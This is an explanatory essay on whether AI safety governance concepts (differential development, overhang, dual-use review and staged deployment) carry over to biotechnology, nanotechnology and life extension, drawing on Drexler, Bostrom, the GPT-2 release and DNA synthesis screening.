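# Which AI safety concepts generalize to biotechnology, nanotechnology and life extension governance

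## What are the four concepts, and what would show that they transferred?

AI safety aims to keep artificial intelligence systems from causing serious harm, and AI governance builds rules and institutions for them. People in both fields use four general ideas about dangerous technology: developing protections before the dangers they guard against, watching for progress that accumulates unused, checking research for possible misuse, and releasing new technology in steps. None of these ideas depends on computers. Biologists, nanotechnology researchers and scientists who study ageing have faced similar decisions, some of them fifty years ago, so there is a record to check the ideas against.

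### The four concepts

Differential development, which some writers call differential technological development, means speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones so that the protective ones arrive first. Anders Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* distinguishes three kinds of protective technology. A safety technology modifies the risky one, as carbon capture does for a coal plant. A defensive technology blocks the harm, and a substitute makes the risky technology unnecessary. Clean energy is a common example, also used in *Risk-sensitive innovation* (Sandbrink et al, 2024). The sooner low-emission power is cheap, the less damage older power sources do.

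The philosopher Nick Bostrom conjectures that unless research effectively stops, people will eventually obtain every important capability that some possible technology could provide. Sandberg starts from this conjecture to explain why the order in which technologies arrive matters. If it's even roughly true, banning a dangerous technology only delays it, but people can still influence which technologies come first. Sandberg gives the example of vaccines, which had no strong reason to come after long-range sea voyages. Had they come first, they could have prevented the massive pandemics that followed European contact with the New World. Influencing the order requires people to foresee what a technology will do and to be able to change when it arrives. Sandbrink et al. conclude that both are sometimes possible.

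Overhang is progress that is possible but not yet realised, and that could therefore arrive suddenly. The word has two main senses. Hardware overhang builds up when a technology pauses while its inputs keep improving. The research group AI Impacts, in *Are There Examples of Overhang for Other Technologies?* (2023), describes the worry with an imaginary five-year worldwide ban on AI progress. Chips go on improving during the ban. When it ends, developers can suddenly train systems with far more computing power than before, and capabilities shoot up until they rejoin the old trend. Anyone who has kept a laptop for six years and then replaced it knows the effect: one big jump, where a neighbour who upgrades every year gets six small ones. The big jump could be worse for safety, because researchers would have had less time to study each generation of systems and everyone else less time to get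 used to it. (An older page by the same group, AI Impacts' *Hardware overhang*, uses the phrase for something else, a world that already has enough computers to run many powerful AI systems before anyone has written the software. No pause is involved.)

A capability overhang exists when people have not yet made full use of available knowledge or tools. OpenAI's *AI for self empowerment* (2026) applies the term to the gap between what AI systems can do and the value most people, businesses and countries get from them. By the company's figures, a typical heavy user of ChatGPT uses seven times as much computing power as a typical user. OpenAI sells the product that would close this gap, and heise online's *OpenAI is concerned about the gap between AI capabilities and applications* notes that the warning is also advertising. OpenAI treats the gap as a missed benefit, but in a safety debate it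 is a worry because somebody might close it quickly and for bad ends.

Dual-use evaluation means assessing research or a product for the harm it could enable as well as its benefits. A pharmacist does a small version of this when limiting sales of pseudoephedrine, a decongestant also used to make methamphetamine. *Ensuring responsible use of life sciences research*, from the World Health Organization (WHO), covers misuse "either inadvertently or deliberately". This groups accidents with attacks, although they need different precautions. A better-sealed laboratory, for example, doesn't stop anyone from using a dangerous recipe published in a journal. WHO's *Questions and answers on governing dual-use research* (2026) advises laboratory heads to consider how readily an organism causes disease, how easily it spreads and how someone might misuse the work. But it acknowledges that no international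 standard exists for weighing the risks of such research against its benefits. Many journal editors voluntarily check manuscripts for such risks, though their methods vary, and many researchers may not notice when their own work has dangerous uses.

Staged deployment is release in steps of growing scale or risk, each conditional on evidence from the last. Learner drivers go through it, with supervised lessons, then a test, then in many places a period of driving alone under restrictions. The European Union's law on releasing genetically modified organisms, *Directive 2001/18/EC* (2001), defines it as loosening containment and enlarging the release gradually, "but only if" evaluation of the earlier steps indicates that the next one can go ahead. A rollout that doubles a company's users every month, whatever happens, is gradual but not staged. Staging is harder with living things because, as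 the directive's preamble notes, they reproduce, cross borders and may have irreversible effects. A release meant to gather evidence could therefore be impossible to undo.

### The three fields

Modern biotechnology began in the early 1970s, when molecular biologists learned to join genetic material from different organisms, a technique called recombinant DNA. In 1974 Paul Berg of Stanford and several colleagues publicly asked other scientists to hold off on certain experiments, fearing that bacteria might acquire antibiotic resistance or cancer-causing genes. The historians Aidinoff and Kaiser point out in *We've Been Here Before* that this work needed only benchtop equipment in ordinary city laboratories, whereas the atomic bomb programme needed secret industrial sites. In 1976 the US government issued rules for the research it funded, drawing on a meeting of biologists at Asilomar in California.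 The field has since added modified crops, made-to-order DNA, edited human embryos and gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or stronger properties. The disputed gain-of-function experiments make a pathogen more dangerous. Gene drives, which are among the newest tools, are genetic elements that more than half of an organism's offspring inherit, so they can spread through a wild population.

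Nanotechnology refers to two very different things. Molecular manufacturing is the proposed building of products by machines that position molecules with atomic precision, an idea that the engineer Eric Drexler made famous in the 1980s. Nanomaterials are substances engineered at a scale of roughly 1 to 100 nanometres (a human hair is tens of thousands of nanometres wide), and they are already sold in sunscreens, coatings and medicines. Critics of molecular manufacturing have worried about machines that copy themselves out of control, while the question about nanomaterials is mostly the familiar one of whether a substance is toxic. A safety rule's success with nanomaterials is therefore not evidence that it would work for self-copying machines. Early public debate compared nanotechnology chiefly to asbestos and genetically modified organisms, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *AI is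 Like… A Literature Review of AI Metaphors*.

Life extension means treatment that aims to slow or reverse ageing itself, so that people live longer and stay healthier. Researchers have lengthened the lives of worms, flies and mice. They gave the mice rapamycin, a drug that doctors give to transplant patients. Trials in people have only begun. A trial that waited for healthy volunteers to die would take decades, so researchers look for surrogate endpoints, which are measurements, such as a blood marker, that stand in for the outcome that matters. Some people haven't waited for trials. Sandberg mentions Elizabeth Parrish, a biotechnology executive who tried to treat her own ageing with an experimental gene therapy, without state oversight. Nobody expects a failed anti-ageing pill to cause a global catastrophe, so this field is a hard test for ideas that people usually defend by pointing to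 catastrophes.

### What counts as transfer

Transfer is the use of a concept from one technology's governance in another's. People can pick up a word without doing anything differently, so the thing to look for is whether the concept guided decisions and improved outcomes. That comes down to four questions:

1. Could someone who accepted the concept work out from it what to do?
2. Did anyone do it?
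3. Did things turn out better, as far as anyone can tell?
4. What did success depend on?

Leo Szilard's attempt to keep knowledge about nuclear fission from spreading illustrates these questions. In 1939 the physicist asked colleagues to stop publishing, and some refused. He then proposed that journals accept papers, to record who had discovered what, but hold them back until release was safe. *Novel Technologies and the Choices We Make*, in Issues in Science and Technology, recounts that some journals went along. But according to Aidinoff and Kaiser, the Soviet physicist Igor Kurchatov and his colleagues noticed that fission papers were disappearing from an American journal, took this as confirmation of their suspicions, and pressed their government harder. The scheme's success depended on everyone's voluntary cooperation, and it had no means of enforcement.

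Answers to the question about conditions transfer best between fields. Sandberg reviews several centuries of bans and controls, from margarine to nuclear weapons, and concludes that a ban can work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible facilities, when few people want it, or when a single authority decides and enforces. Bans tend to fail when people can build the technology cheaply and out of sight, when they badly want it, and when many parties are involved. Most of these conditions can be checked in advance. AI is a mixed case because training the most advanced systems takes enormous data centres, but *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution* (2025) notes that models spread cheaply once a developer has released their weights, the learned numbers that make a model work.

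### Why the record is hard to read

It is much harder to establish whether things turned out better than whether anyone acted. Even Szilard's campaign can be read in more than one way, and the readings could both be right. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reports that the researcher Katja Grace found limited or ambiguous success in the campaign, since the secrecy probably contributed to later censorship mechanisms and made physicists think harder about what their research could lead to. Measuring the overall effect would require knowing what would have happened if Szilard had kept quiet in 1939, which no one can observe. Hatz reports two related objections from historians of the nuclear case, that history has no direct counterfactuals and that a single case is a poor basis for a lesson.

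It is also hard to tell whether a ban prevented a disaster that never came. Sandberg counts the 1977 treaty against hostile weather modification among the better-documented successes, and no army has militarily useful weather weapons today. But cloud seeding, which had been tried in the Vietnam War, was limited and unreliable, so the treaty may have only banned something that didn't work. Human reproductive cloning raises the same doubt. Most countries ban it, but almost nobody wants it, and Sandberg attributes the bans' success to this low demand.

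Years without a disaster are weak evidence that a precaution works. Suppose that some danger has a 2% chance of causing a disaster each year, and that a precaution halves the chance to 1%. The probability of ten quiet years is then about 90% with the precaution ($0.99^{10}$) and 82% without it ($0.98^{10}$). An observer would learn almost nothing from those ten years about whether the precaution works, even though it halved the risk. For fifty quiet years the probabilities are 61% and 36%, which is stronger evidence, but luck alone could still produce that record. These assumptions are also generous, since nobody knows the actual yearly risk.

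Some scholars are more confident that years without a disaster show that governance worked. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a study for the research organisation RAND, counts the fact that no state has used nuclear weapons in war since 1945 as an unequivocal success. Vermeer also has stronger evidence than the absence of disaster. President Kennedy predicted that 15, 20 or 25 countries might have the bomb by the 1970s, but only ten have ever acquired it, and one of those, South Africa, gave it up. The forecast helps estimate what would have happened without governance, though Kennedy may simply have been too pessimistic. Vermeer defines failure narrowly, as an outcome widely seen as bad that results from a breach of existing controls, so a disaster in an area without controls would not count.

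Changed decisions are stronger evidence than the absence of disasters. If a reviewer made a laboratory redesign an experiment, or a regulator refused the next stage of a release, there are usually documents, and one can ask what would have happened that week without the intervention. The claim that a policy changed a decision is smaller than the claim that it prevented a catastrophe, but it can be checked.

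### The argument over analogies

People reason about AI by analogy, even when the analogies are poor. The Institute for Law & AI review collects 55 of them, from a brain to a weapon of mass destruction, and argues that the choice affects policy. Calling AI a "product", for instance, suggests product-safety law, which may miss dangers that arise during development. The effect has limits, though. In a 2011 experiment that the review cites, people who read about crime as a "virus" leaned more towards public-health measures than people who read about it as a "beast", but most of the "virus" group still preferred tougher policing.

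In *Metaphors for AI, and why I don’t like them*, the computer scientist Boaz Barak (2023) prefers to avoid metaphors because he thinks modern AI is fundamentally new and nobody understands it well enough for confident analogies. Other critics have more specific complaints, mostly about the comparison with nuclear weapons. They argue that AI, unlike a bomb, is a general-purpose technology, that software is hard to detect, that private companies do much of the research, and that experts disagree about AI's risks, while few people disagreed about the risks of nuclear weapons after Hiroshima.

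Hatz reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history for AI governance and defends the practice. Hatz argues that most of the objections assume an analogy is meant to supply a policy to copy. The works also use analogies to borrow vocabulary such as "deterrence", to learn what not to do, and to make it possible to discuss ambitious proposals. None of these uses requires the two technologies to be much alike. Finding that a nuclear policy would fail for AI because of some difference between them is also informative.

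This is a fair defence of reading history, but if likeness and unlikeness both count in an analogy's favour, it's hard to see what would count against it. Only modest uses of analogy withstand the critics' objections. For example, nuclear history can supply the idea of an international inspectorate without giving any reason to expect that one would work for AI. Expecting that would require checking the critics' list of differences to see whether the conditions that made nuclear inspection work are present again.

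Another response to the critics is to compare several cases instead of relying on one. Aidinoff and Kaiser complain that commentators keep returning to the Manhattan Project or to Asilomar, and they set three histories side by side: nuclear secrecy, biotechnology in the 1970s and the lie detector. The nuclear case alone would mainly illustrate excessive control, since officials used classification to silence critics and the Soviet Union built its bomb regardless. The lie detector is nearly the opposite case. American judges kept it out of criminal trials from the 1920s, but in 1983 a government office estimated that employers and others outside the federal government were giving more than a million tests a year for job decisions alone. Vermeer compares four technologies and says the closest model depends on how AI develops. Nuclear governance is closer if dangerous AI needs vast resources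 and physical equipment that inspectors can monitor, while genetic engineering is closer if dangerous AI is easy to get.

Several cases are better evidence than one, but not by as much as their number suggests, because they are hand-picked and aren't independent. Vermeer chose technologies that influential people had already proposed as models for AI. Berg's group in 1974 took much the same approach as Szilard in 1939, and the nanotechnology debate borrowed comparisons from the debate over modified organisms. If one field copies a precaution from another and both then go a decade without a serious incident, that is closer to one trial of the precaution than to two.

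## Did these concepts start in AI safety?

Most of these concepts did not start in AI safety. Dual-use evaluation and staged deployment came to AI from biology, medicine and computer security. Differential development grew out of a debate about nanotechnology in which AI was a secondary worry. Hardware overhang is the exception, because the people who described it were thinking about computers. Even so, Eric Drexler had described something like the reverse in the 1980s.

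### Drexler's plan for surviving nanotechnology

Drexler's *Engines of Creation* (1986) centers on the assembler, a hypothetical machine that could build almost anything to atomic precision, including copies of itself. Writers had worried about machines multiplying out of control since the 1910s, but *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, a 2004 survey by Robert Freitas and Ralph Merkle, credits Drexler with the first discussion of safeguards for self-replicating molecular machines.

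Drexler concludes that people couldn't simply stop the research, because if some researchers abstain, others will do the work, and if one country bans it, another, possibly more repressive, will take the lead. Drexler thinks a worldwide treaty might work for nuclear weapons, which need rare isotopes and large installations. But ordinary biochemistry leads to nanotechnology in small steps, as ordinary computing leads to AI, and each step is useful in itself, so negotiators would have no natural place to draw the line. Inspectors would also have to find microscopic machines and software, perhaps in a basement. Enforcing a ban by conquest would mean occupying nuclear-armed countries and then watching the whole world indefinitely.

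So Drexler settled for delaying particular dangers until defences were ready. He thought the democracies could build assemblers first and wanted them to use their lead to gain time. Researchers would work with sealed assembler laboratories, tiny enclosures that let information out but no devices. The public would get limited assemblers, which could make only certain products. The details of the first general assemblers would stay secret. Meanwhile engineers would develop "active shields", automated defences that would fight dangerous replicators roughly as white blood cells fight bacteria. To find designs that work, engineers, hackers and hobbyists would set attackers and defenders against each other inside the sealed laboratories. The most promising shields would then go through trials in Earthlike environments in space.

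A shield in this sense must protect without threatening anyone. Drexler illustrates this with missile defence, which was being debated in 1986. Most systems that can shoot down missiles can also shoot down the other side's defences or blockade space. A system that fired only at massive flights of missiles, whoever launched them, couldn't do either. This test is stricter than asking whether a technology is meant for defence, and many supposedly defensive technologies would fail it.

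Drexler's main evidence that shields could work is biological. Bodies still fight off viruses and bacteria after a billion-year arms race, and defenders have the advantage of home ground. He admits that such defences have often failed too, but he understates how much this matters. When an immune system fails, one animal dies, whereas a failed shield could mean the loss of the whole biosphere. The plan also depends on the leading power keeping its rivals from catching up, so that shields only face what someone can build in secret. It also needs automated engineering systems that work a million times faster than people and could put a million years of design into the shields in a single year. So a plan for surviving nanotechnology already relied on very capable AI that did what its owners wanted.

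The same plan includes a version of staged deployment. A later chapter on safety from the Foresight Institute, which Drexler co-founded to prepare for nanotechnology, divides nanomachines into experimental devices and approved products. Once a device had passed inspection, it could become cheap and abundant, so people would get what they wanted without breaking safety rules. Nobody has tried any of this because nobody has built a general assembler. In *Engines of Creation 2.0*, Drexler (2006) recalls that molecular manufacturing became taboo in the United States for a decade.

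### How Bostrom turned it into a general principle

*Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002) surveyed the ways in which humanity might go extinct or permanently lose its potential. The paper clearly drew on the nanotechnology debate. Bostrom had presented an earlier version at a Foresight Institute gathering in 2001, and the paper uses Drexler's term "active shield". It lists sudden disasters roughly from most to least probable, with deliberate misuse of nanotechnology first and badly programmed superintelligence (AI with an enormous intellectual advantage over people) fourth.

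Section 9.4 of the paper introduces the term "differential technological development". Bostrom's version would speed up beneficial technologies in general, "especially those that ameliorate the hazards posed by other technologies". He prefers this to bans because, in a world of many independent powers and limited surveillance, somebody will probably develop any technology that promises large profits and doesn't need rare materials or big factories. A ban on ozone-destroying chemicals that 99% of factories obey does most of the good of a perfect ban, but a single release of destructive self-replicating machines might be enough to end the world. If each of 100 laboratories has a 1% chance of breaking a ban, independently of the others, the chance that at least one does is about 63% ($1 - 0.99^{100}$).

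Delays, like bans, fail to stop everyone, and for the same reasons. Bostrom's proposal is still easier to carry out than a ban, because the delay only has to last until the protection is in place. This assumes that someone can build the protection. Bostrom expects a destructive nanobot to be considerably easier to build than a defence against one, and so predicts a period of vulnerability.

For nanotechnology, Bostrom wants defences in place before many independent powers acquire the means of attack. For biotechnology, he would promote research into vaccines, antibacterial and antiviral drugs, protective gear, sensors and diagnostics, and delay biological weapons and the means of spreading them. These lists are easy to agree with because they cover only the clearest cases. The Australian mousepox experiment, which Bostrom also discusses, is harder to classify. Researchers trying to make a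 contraceptive virus for pest control accidentally made one that killed all the unvaccinated mice and half of the vaccinated ones. Nobody could have classified that project correctly from its purpose. Bostrom counts advances that help attack and defence equally as neutral, or as welcome if "responsible" countries make them, but countries will disagree about which of them are responsible.

Bostrom also argues that superintelligence should come before nanotechnology. A superintelligence could advise on policy, and it would speed up nanotechnology enough to shorten the time between the first dangerous replicators and adequate shields. Nanotechnology would do little to make superintelligence safer, unless the safest route to superintelligence is uploading (copying human minds into computers). He adds that people will have to face the dangers of superintelligence eventually in any case.

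This argument depends on how much hurrying superintelligence would increase its risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each technology has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, and that having superintelligence first would cut the risk from nanotechnology to 2%. Humanity then has an 88% chance of surviving both if superintelligence comes first ($0.9 \times 0.98$) and an 81% chance if nanotechnology does ($0.9 \times 0.9$). But if hurrying superintelligence doubles its own risk to 20%, the 88% falls to 78% ($0.8 \times 0.98$), and nanotechnology should come first. So the concept can support either hurrying AI or slowing it, depending on a guess about how its risk changes with time.

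### Designs waiting for tools, and chips waiting for software

Design-ahead is Drexler's term for designing devices before the tools to build them exist. An engineer who knows the relevant physics can design a machine today and keep the plans until someone invents an assembler. Products could then follow quickly.

Bostrom's paper describes how this could become a threat. He imagines that a leading laboratory has just built the first fairly general assembler. Plans for dangerous replicators are already on the internet because people have been designing ahead, and most of the research behind the assembler is in the open literature, so other laboratories will soon have one too. The danger has built up without hurting anyone, and becomes immediate once the assembler exists. Bostrom proposes that states limit and monitor the use of assemblers until countermeasures are ready and, if all persuasion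 fails, use force against states that refuse.

The economist Robin Hanson objects in *My Critique Of Drexler* that Drexler's only argument for expecting nanotechnology to arrive suddenly is that a mature version could do many things quickly. Hanson points out that jet planes circle the world fast, but that hardly implied that the first nation with any industry could take over the world. Design-ahead is a partial reply because it would shorten the time between the first assembler and its products, although untested designs may well not work. But it gives no reason to expect the first assembler itself to come as a surprise.

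The AI argument goes the other way. The phrase "hardware overhang" was in use by late 2008, when Hanson and Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, debated online whether AI systems would be able to improve their own capabilities very quickly. Sandberg set out the reasoning in *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), a summary of a talk he gave with the researcher Carl Shulman. If hardware is holding AI back, the first human-level AI will need nearly all the computing power its makers can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies, and further progress will have to wait for better chips. If software is the obstacle, chips will keep improving while researchers look for the missing insight. The result is hardware overhang in its older sense, where there is enough computing power to run many copies at once, or faster ones.

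Sandberg and Shulman saw signs that software was holding back AI. Since 1970, hardware capacity had grown a billionfold and the number of people in computer science twentyfold, but machine intelligence had not improved as radically. They concluded that if AI came late, it would come abruptly, leaving societies unprepared and with little time to make the systems safe. This gives some support to Bostrom's preference for early superintelligence.

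In both arguments, something useful accumulates while an essential part is missing, and a longer wait means a bigger jump once that part arrives. Drexler's argument concerns designs that accumulate before anyone has the hardware to build them, whereas Sandberg and Shulman's concerns hardware that accumulates before anyone has a design to run on it. Designs cost almost nothing to copy, so one leak can make them available to everyone, while chips are expensive and have owners. But those owners know that their chips work, and nobody can know that about an untested replicator. The remedies also differ. People can withhold a dangerous design or design defences in advance. Withholding chips would mean holding back an industry that sells them for many other purposes, and Sandberg himself asked who would want to slow down Moore's law, the long-running growth in what a chip can do.

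In the argument against pausing AI that AI Impacts described in 2023, by contrast, a ban causes the pile-up. AI Impacts' *Cruxes for overhang* uses "overhang" more broadly, for how much leading laboratories could quickly raise their systems' capabilities if they wanted to and were allowed to. Overhang in this sense can be measured in orders of magnitude of training computation. Evidence for one of these claims isn't necessarily evidence for the others.

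There is little sign that AI writers took the concept of overhang from Drexler. In his post, Sandberg reasons from trends in computing and doesn't mention nanotechnology. But he and Bostrom were colleagues at Oxford, so the AI version may not be a fully independent discovery.

### What AI took from laboratories and clinics

Biologists argued about the misuse of their research long before most AI researchers did. *Dual Use Concerns of Generative AI and Large Language Models* (2023) traces their concern to recombinant DNA in the 1970s. After the 2001 anthrax attacks in the United States, the debate turned to bioterrorism, and its current phase began in 2005, when researchers published a reconstruction of the 1918 influenza virus.

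An influential early statement for AI came thirteen years later. *The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2018) called AI a dual-use technology and recommended importing practices from fields with "more mature methods for addressing dual-use concerns". One such practice was assessing risks before publishing research in areas of special concern. But the report's leading example of a mature field was computer security. It drew on a workshop whose listed experts worked on AI safety, drones, cybersecurity, autonomous weapons and counterterrorism, and the list doesn't mention biology.

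Ovadya and Whittlestone (2019), in *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research*, took more from biology and medicine in their work on software that produces realistic fake images, voices and text. They borrowed internal safety officers, random outside audits and graded containment levels from laboratory safety. The AI company Anthropic later based its AI safety levels on laboratory containment levels. Ovadya and Whittlestone also borrowed the practice of matching scrutiny to risk from the boards that review drug trials and other research on people. Such a board may exempt a study, review it quickly or examine it in full, and it can suspend a study it has already approved. They warned that the existence of these practices elsewhere doesn't show that people apply them widely or that they do more good than harm, and left that question to others.

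Drexler had already raised some of the difficulties they foresaw in his 1986 work. Research often advances so gradually that nobody can say where the dangerous part begins, which they call the slow drip problem. If some researchers hold back, others may defect and gain an advantage. They add that two innocent pieces of research can be dangerous in combination, and that a field's goal may itself be usable as a weapon, since a program that converses convincingly can support people or manipulate them. This last difficulty makes containment levels hard to copy, because a laboratory can look up the level for Ebola, but no list of hazards has a comparable entry for a general-purpose program.

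### GPT-2 as an early trial

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), but withheld it and released a model with 124 million parameters instead. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) gave misleading news, impersonation and automated spam as possible misuses, and pointed to biotechnology and cybersecurity as fields with long-running debates about responsible publication. OpenAI called the decision an experiment and admitted that other researchers were able to reproduce its results.

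In May the company adopted the name "staged release" and said it wanted to give people time to assess the models and their effects after each stage. It released a model with 355 million parameters that month, one with 774 million in August and the full model in November. Meanwhile it shared larger versions with outside researchers, who studied, for example, whether readers believed the text and whether extremists could use it.

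This was staged deployment in a loose sense. In August OpenAI wrote that a partner's findings, or malicious use of the latest model, could change its plan to release the full one, but it did not specify which findings would do so. By November, researchers at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies had shown that extremists could adapt GPT-2 to write propaganda for four different ideologies. OpenAI's own detector caught about 95% of the full model's text, less than the 99.9% accuracy that the company had suggested in August a detector would probably need, at minimum, in real use.

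Other findings favoured release. OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse, and in a Cornell University survey people rated the credibility of the full model's text at 6.91 out of 10, compared with 6.72 for the August model's. OpenAI said this small increase made it more inclined to release the full model. But the May model had scored 6.07, so most of the increase since May had come with the August release. This is an example of the slow drip problem, in which a developer who compares each model only with the one before it can approve a long series of steps, none of them alarming.

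OpenAI's control over the outcome was also shrinking. By August it had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained a version with 8.3 billion parameters. By November other developers had released larger language models, and OpenAI continued its staged release partly to give the field a complete test case. Staging changed decisions at OpenAI and elsewhere. The AI company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington took similar approaches with their own models. Whether staging prevented harm is much less clear, since there may have been little harm to prevent.

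### What borrowing does to the test

Bostrom's 2002 account of differential development already included vaccines and diagnostics. When biosecurity specialists today recommend developing these ahead of dangerous pathogens, they may be right, and they may have excellent reasons of their own, but their agreement isn't independent confirmation of a concept used in AI safety. Similarly, a nanotechnology plan that resembles differential development can't confirm the concept if the concept came from that plan.

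Dual-use evaluation began in biology, moved to AI, and is now applied to the AI tools that biologists use, so it isn't surprising that the concept fits them. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of these tools, reports on 57 that assessors examined in detail. Of these, 82.5% had at least one open-source component, and 61.5% of the ones that the assessors considered potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The review also finds that developers and policymakers have no clear, consistently applied boundaries for which capabilities create the greatest risk, a difficulty that dual-use evaluation already had in biology.

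Evidence about how a concept worked in practice is useful wherever the concept originated, and failures in its original field are especially informative. Biologists designed dual-use review for their own work, which mostly involves identifiable organisms and laboratories that an inspector can visit. If reviewers often miss dangerous work under those conditions, AI developers have little reason to expect better results with software that anyone can copy.

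## Has developing defences first worked in biotechnology?

In biotechnology, people have sometimes invented a defence early but taken decades to use it properly. Companies that sell made-to-order DNA had software for spotting dangerous orders by the mid-2000s, but US rules that require independent checks of such software only take full effect in October 2027. Such delays are a problem for differential development, which is mostly a theory about the order in which technologies arrive.

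### When one technology can make another safer

In *Differential technology development: preprint on the concept* (2022), Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues adapted Bostrom's idea for governments, companies and charities that fund research. They complained that efforts at responsible innovation mostly looked at one technology at a time. Someone who funds many projects can also ask whether one would lower the risk from another.

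Sandberg, one of the five authors, gives biological examples of safety technologies, defensive technologies and substitutes. Engineers could make a modified organism safer by giving it a different genetic code, so that its genes wouldn't work in wild species. A vaccine against a whole class of viruses would defend against the members that researchers have made more dangerous. Some researchers have proposed vaccines carried by a live virus that spreads among wild animals. A vaccine that did the same job without the virus would be a substitute.

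Restrictions can delay a danger, but not reliably. Sandberg observes that bans affect research and business more than they affect the technology itself, because most researchers work openly and need grants, and companies fear lawsuits. But researchers can get around a restriction if they find other funding. A 1996 law stopped US federal funding for research that creates, destroys or harms human embryos, which covered most work on embryonic stem cells. Private funders and US states paid for the work instead, and the research continued.

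Speeding up a defence is easiest when engineers can improve something that already exists. The price of solar panels has fallen by about 20% with each doubling of the total amount shipped. Ten doublings at that rate cut the price by almost 90% ($0.8^{10} \approx 0.11$), so money spent on solar power while it was still uncompetitive helped make it cheap. Sandberg thinks solar power is a better model for speeding up defences than the Manhattan Project or the Moon landings, each of which used a noticeable fraction of a superpower's budget. He also thinks it is a good sign when a technology is unglamorous, since a modest grant may go further in a neglected field.

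A funder also has to forecast whether a technology will protect people on balance, and roughly when the technology and the danger will arrive. Even specialists can get this badly wrong. In the 1960s Soviet military censors let Pyotr Ufimtsev publish his work on surfaces that don't reflect radar because they saw no reason to keep it secret. American engineers translated his book and used it for the stealth bomber. Sandberg thinks forecasts are more reliable when the risk comes from a technology's defining feature, when progress is gradual, or when the technology spreads slowly. An experiment meant to make a pathogen more transmissible meets the first condition, so its danger is easy to foresee. The law review article *Social Control of Technological Risks* similarly concludes that people manage risks better when they understand what causes the harm, even if the technology is new.

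The 2022 paper also argued that the approach can help even late in the spread of a harmful technology. But its claims became more modest with revision, and by 2023 it presented what it had first called a "principle" as only one lens for generating options, which policymakers would then have to weigh more broadly.

### An invented example

Suppose a danger arrives in year 10 and the defence against it arrives in year 12, leaving people exposed for two years. If a funder speeds up the defence by three years, it arrives in year 9, before the danger, and there is no period of exposure. If a regulator instead delays the danger by one year, people are still exposed for one year.

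Now suppose the defensive research also speeds up the danger, perhaps because both depend on the same knowledge of how a virus infects cells. The defence still arrives in year 9. If the danger comes one year sooner than it would have, both arrive together. If it comes two years sooner, there is one exposed year, which is still better than doing nothing. If it comes three years sooner, there are two exposed years again, starting in year 7.

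Few defences work perfectly, so counting only exposed years leaves out the risk that remains once a defence is in use. Suppose the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 1% in exposed years and 0.1% once the defence is in use. The last column below adds up these yearly chances until year 30, which slightly overstates the total chance of a catastrophe.

| What happens | Danger arrives | Defence arrives | Exposed years | Risk by year 30 |
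|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody intervenes | Year 10 | Year 12 | 2 | 3.8% |
| Danger delayed by one year | Year 11 | Year 12 | 1 | 2.8% |
| Defence three years sooner | Year 10 | Year 9 | 0 | 2.0% |
| Defence three years sooner, danger two years sooner | Year 8 | Year 9 | 1 | 3.1% |
| Defence three years sooner, danger three years sooner | Year 7 | Year 9 | 2 | 4.1% |

A successful defensive programme can leave everyone worse off, as in the last row. People there are exposed for as many years as if nobody had intervened, but their total risk is higher because the danger has existed for three more years.

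A defence also has to be in use to count as having arrived. If a company invents it in year 9 and customers adopt it in year 12, speeding up the invention has achieved nothing. Spending money on adoption might then shorten the exposed period more than spending it on further research.

### Vaccines and pathogen detection

Vaccines fit the framework well. Sandberg lists three conditions under which a technical fix tends to work: it acts directly on the cause of the problem, people can agree on whether it worked, and it improves on an existing technical core. A vaccine acts directly on infection, researchers can count how many people fall ill in a trial, and developers can reuse methods that worked before. The first COVID-19 vaccines reached the public in December 2020, about eleven months after scientists published the virus's genome. That was too late for a great many people, but earlier work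 on coronaviruses and vaccine methods had shortened the wait.

It's unclear whether the fast development of COVID-19 vaccines was a success for differential development as a concept. People have ordinary reasons to develop vaccines, and would have done so even if nobody had thought about the order in which technologies should arrive. The vaccines are good evidence that money and preparation can speed up a defence, but weak evidence about defence against a deliberate attack, because an attacker could choose a pathogen for which no vaccine exists.

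Detection has a worse record. *Deterrence by Resilience* (Sherwood-Randall, McQuade et al., 2026) treats COVID-19 as a stress test that exposed failures in existing monitoring. Much of its chapter on detection covers the infrastructure, financing and governance that a permanent system would need. The Federation of American Scientists' *Transforming American Biosecurity* (2026) is harsher. Six years after the start of a pandemic that gave everyone a reason to fix the problem, it calls US biosecurity governance "structurally incapable" of detecting and responding to certain classes of threats.

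This is unfortunate, because detection looks like one of the safer defences to speed up. An attacker would learn little about making a pathogen from a network that checks sewage or hospital samples for unusual ones. Attackers may learn which pathogens the network can't detect, but its operators can keep some of that information secret.

### Screening orders for DNA

Laboratories often buy DNA by sending a sequence to a company, which makes the molecule and posts it back. In 2002 researchers made poliovirus by chemical synthesis, which showed that this service could be dangerous. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) describes the response. In the mid-2000s private organisations wrote screening software that DNA companies could choose to use. The software compares an order with sequences from known pathogens and toxins, and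 a careful company also checks who is buying. In 2009 several large suppliers formed the International Gene Synthesis Consortium, whose members agree to screen both orders and buyers.

The US government issued its first comprehensive guidance for suppliers in 2010, according to *Why universal gene synthesis screening protects American biotech*, an article published by the Washington Examiner and the think tank AEI. This guidance was also voluntary. The scheme was an achievement, since companies took on a cost that no law required. But a voluntary scheme doesn't cover suppliers who stay out, and an attacker needs only one such supplier.

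How much this matters depends on what happens after a refusal. Suppose 80% of suppliers screen perfectly, the rest don't screen, and an attacker picks suppliers at random. The first order has a 20% chance of going to a supplier that doesn't screen. If a refusal has no consequences, the attacker can try again, and the chance of finding such a supplier within five attempts is 67% ($1 - 0.8^5$). If the first refusal leads the police to visit the attacker, the chance stays close to 20%.

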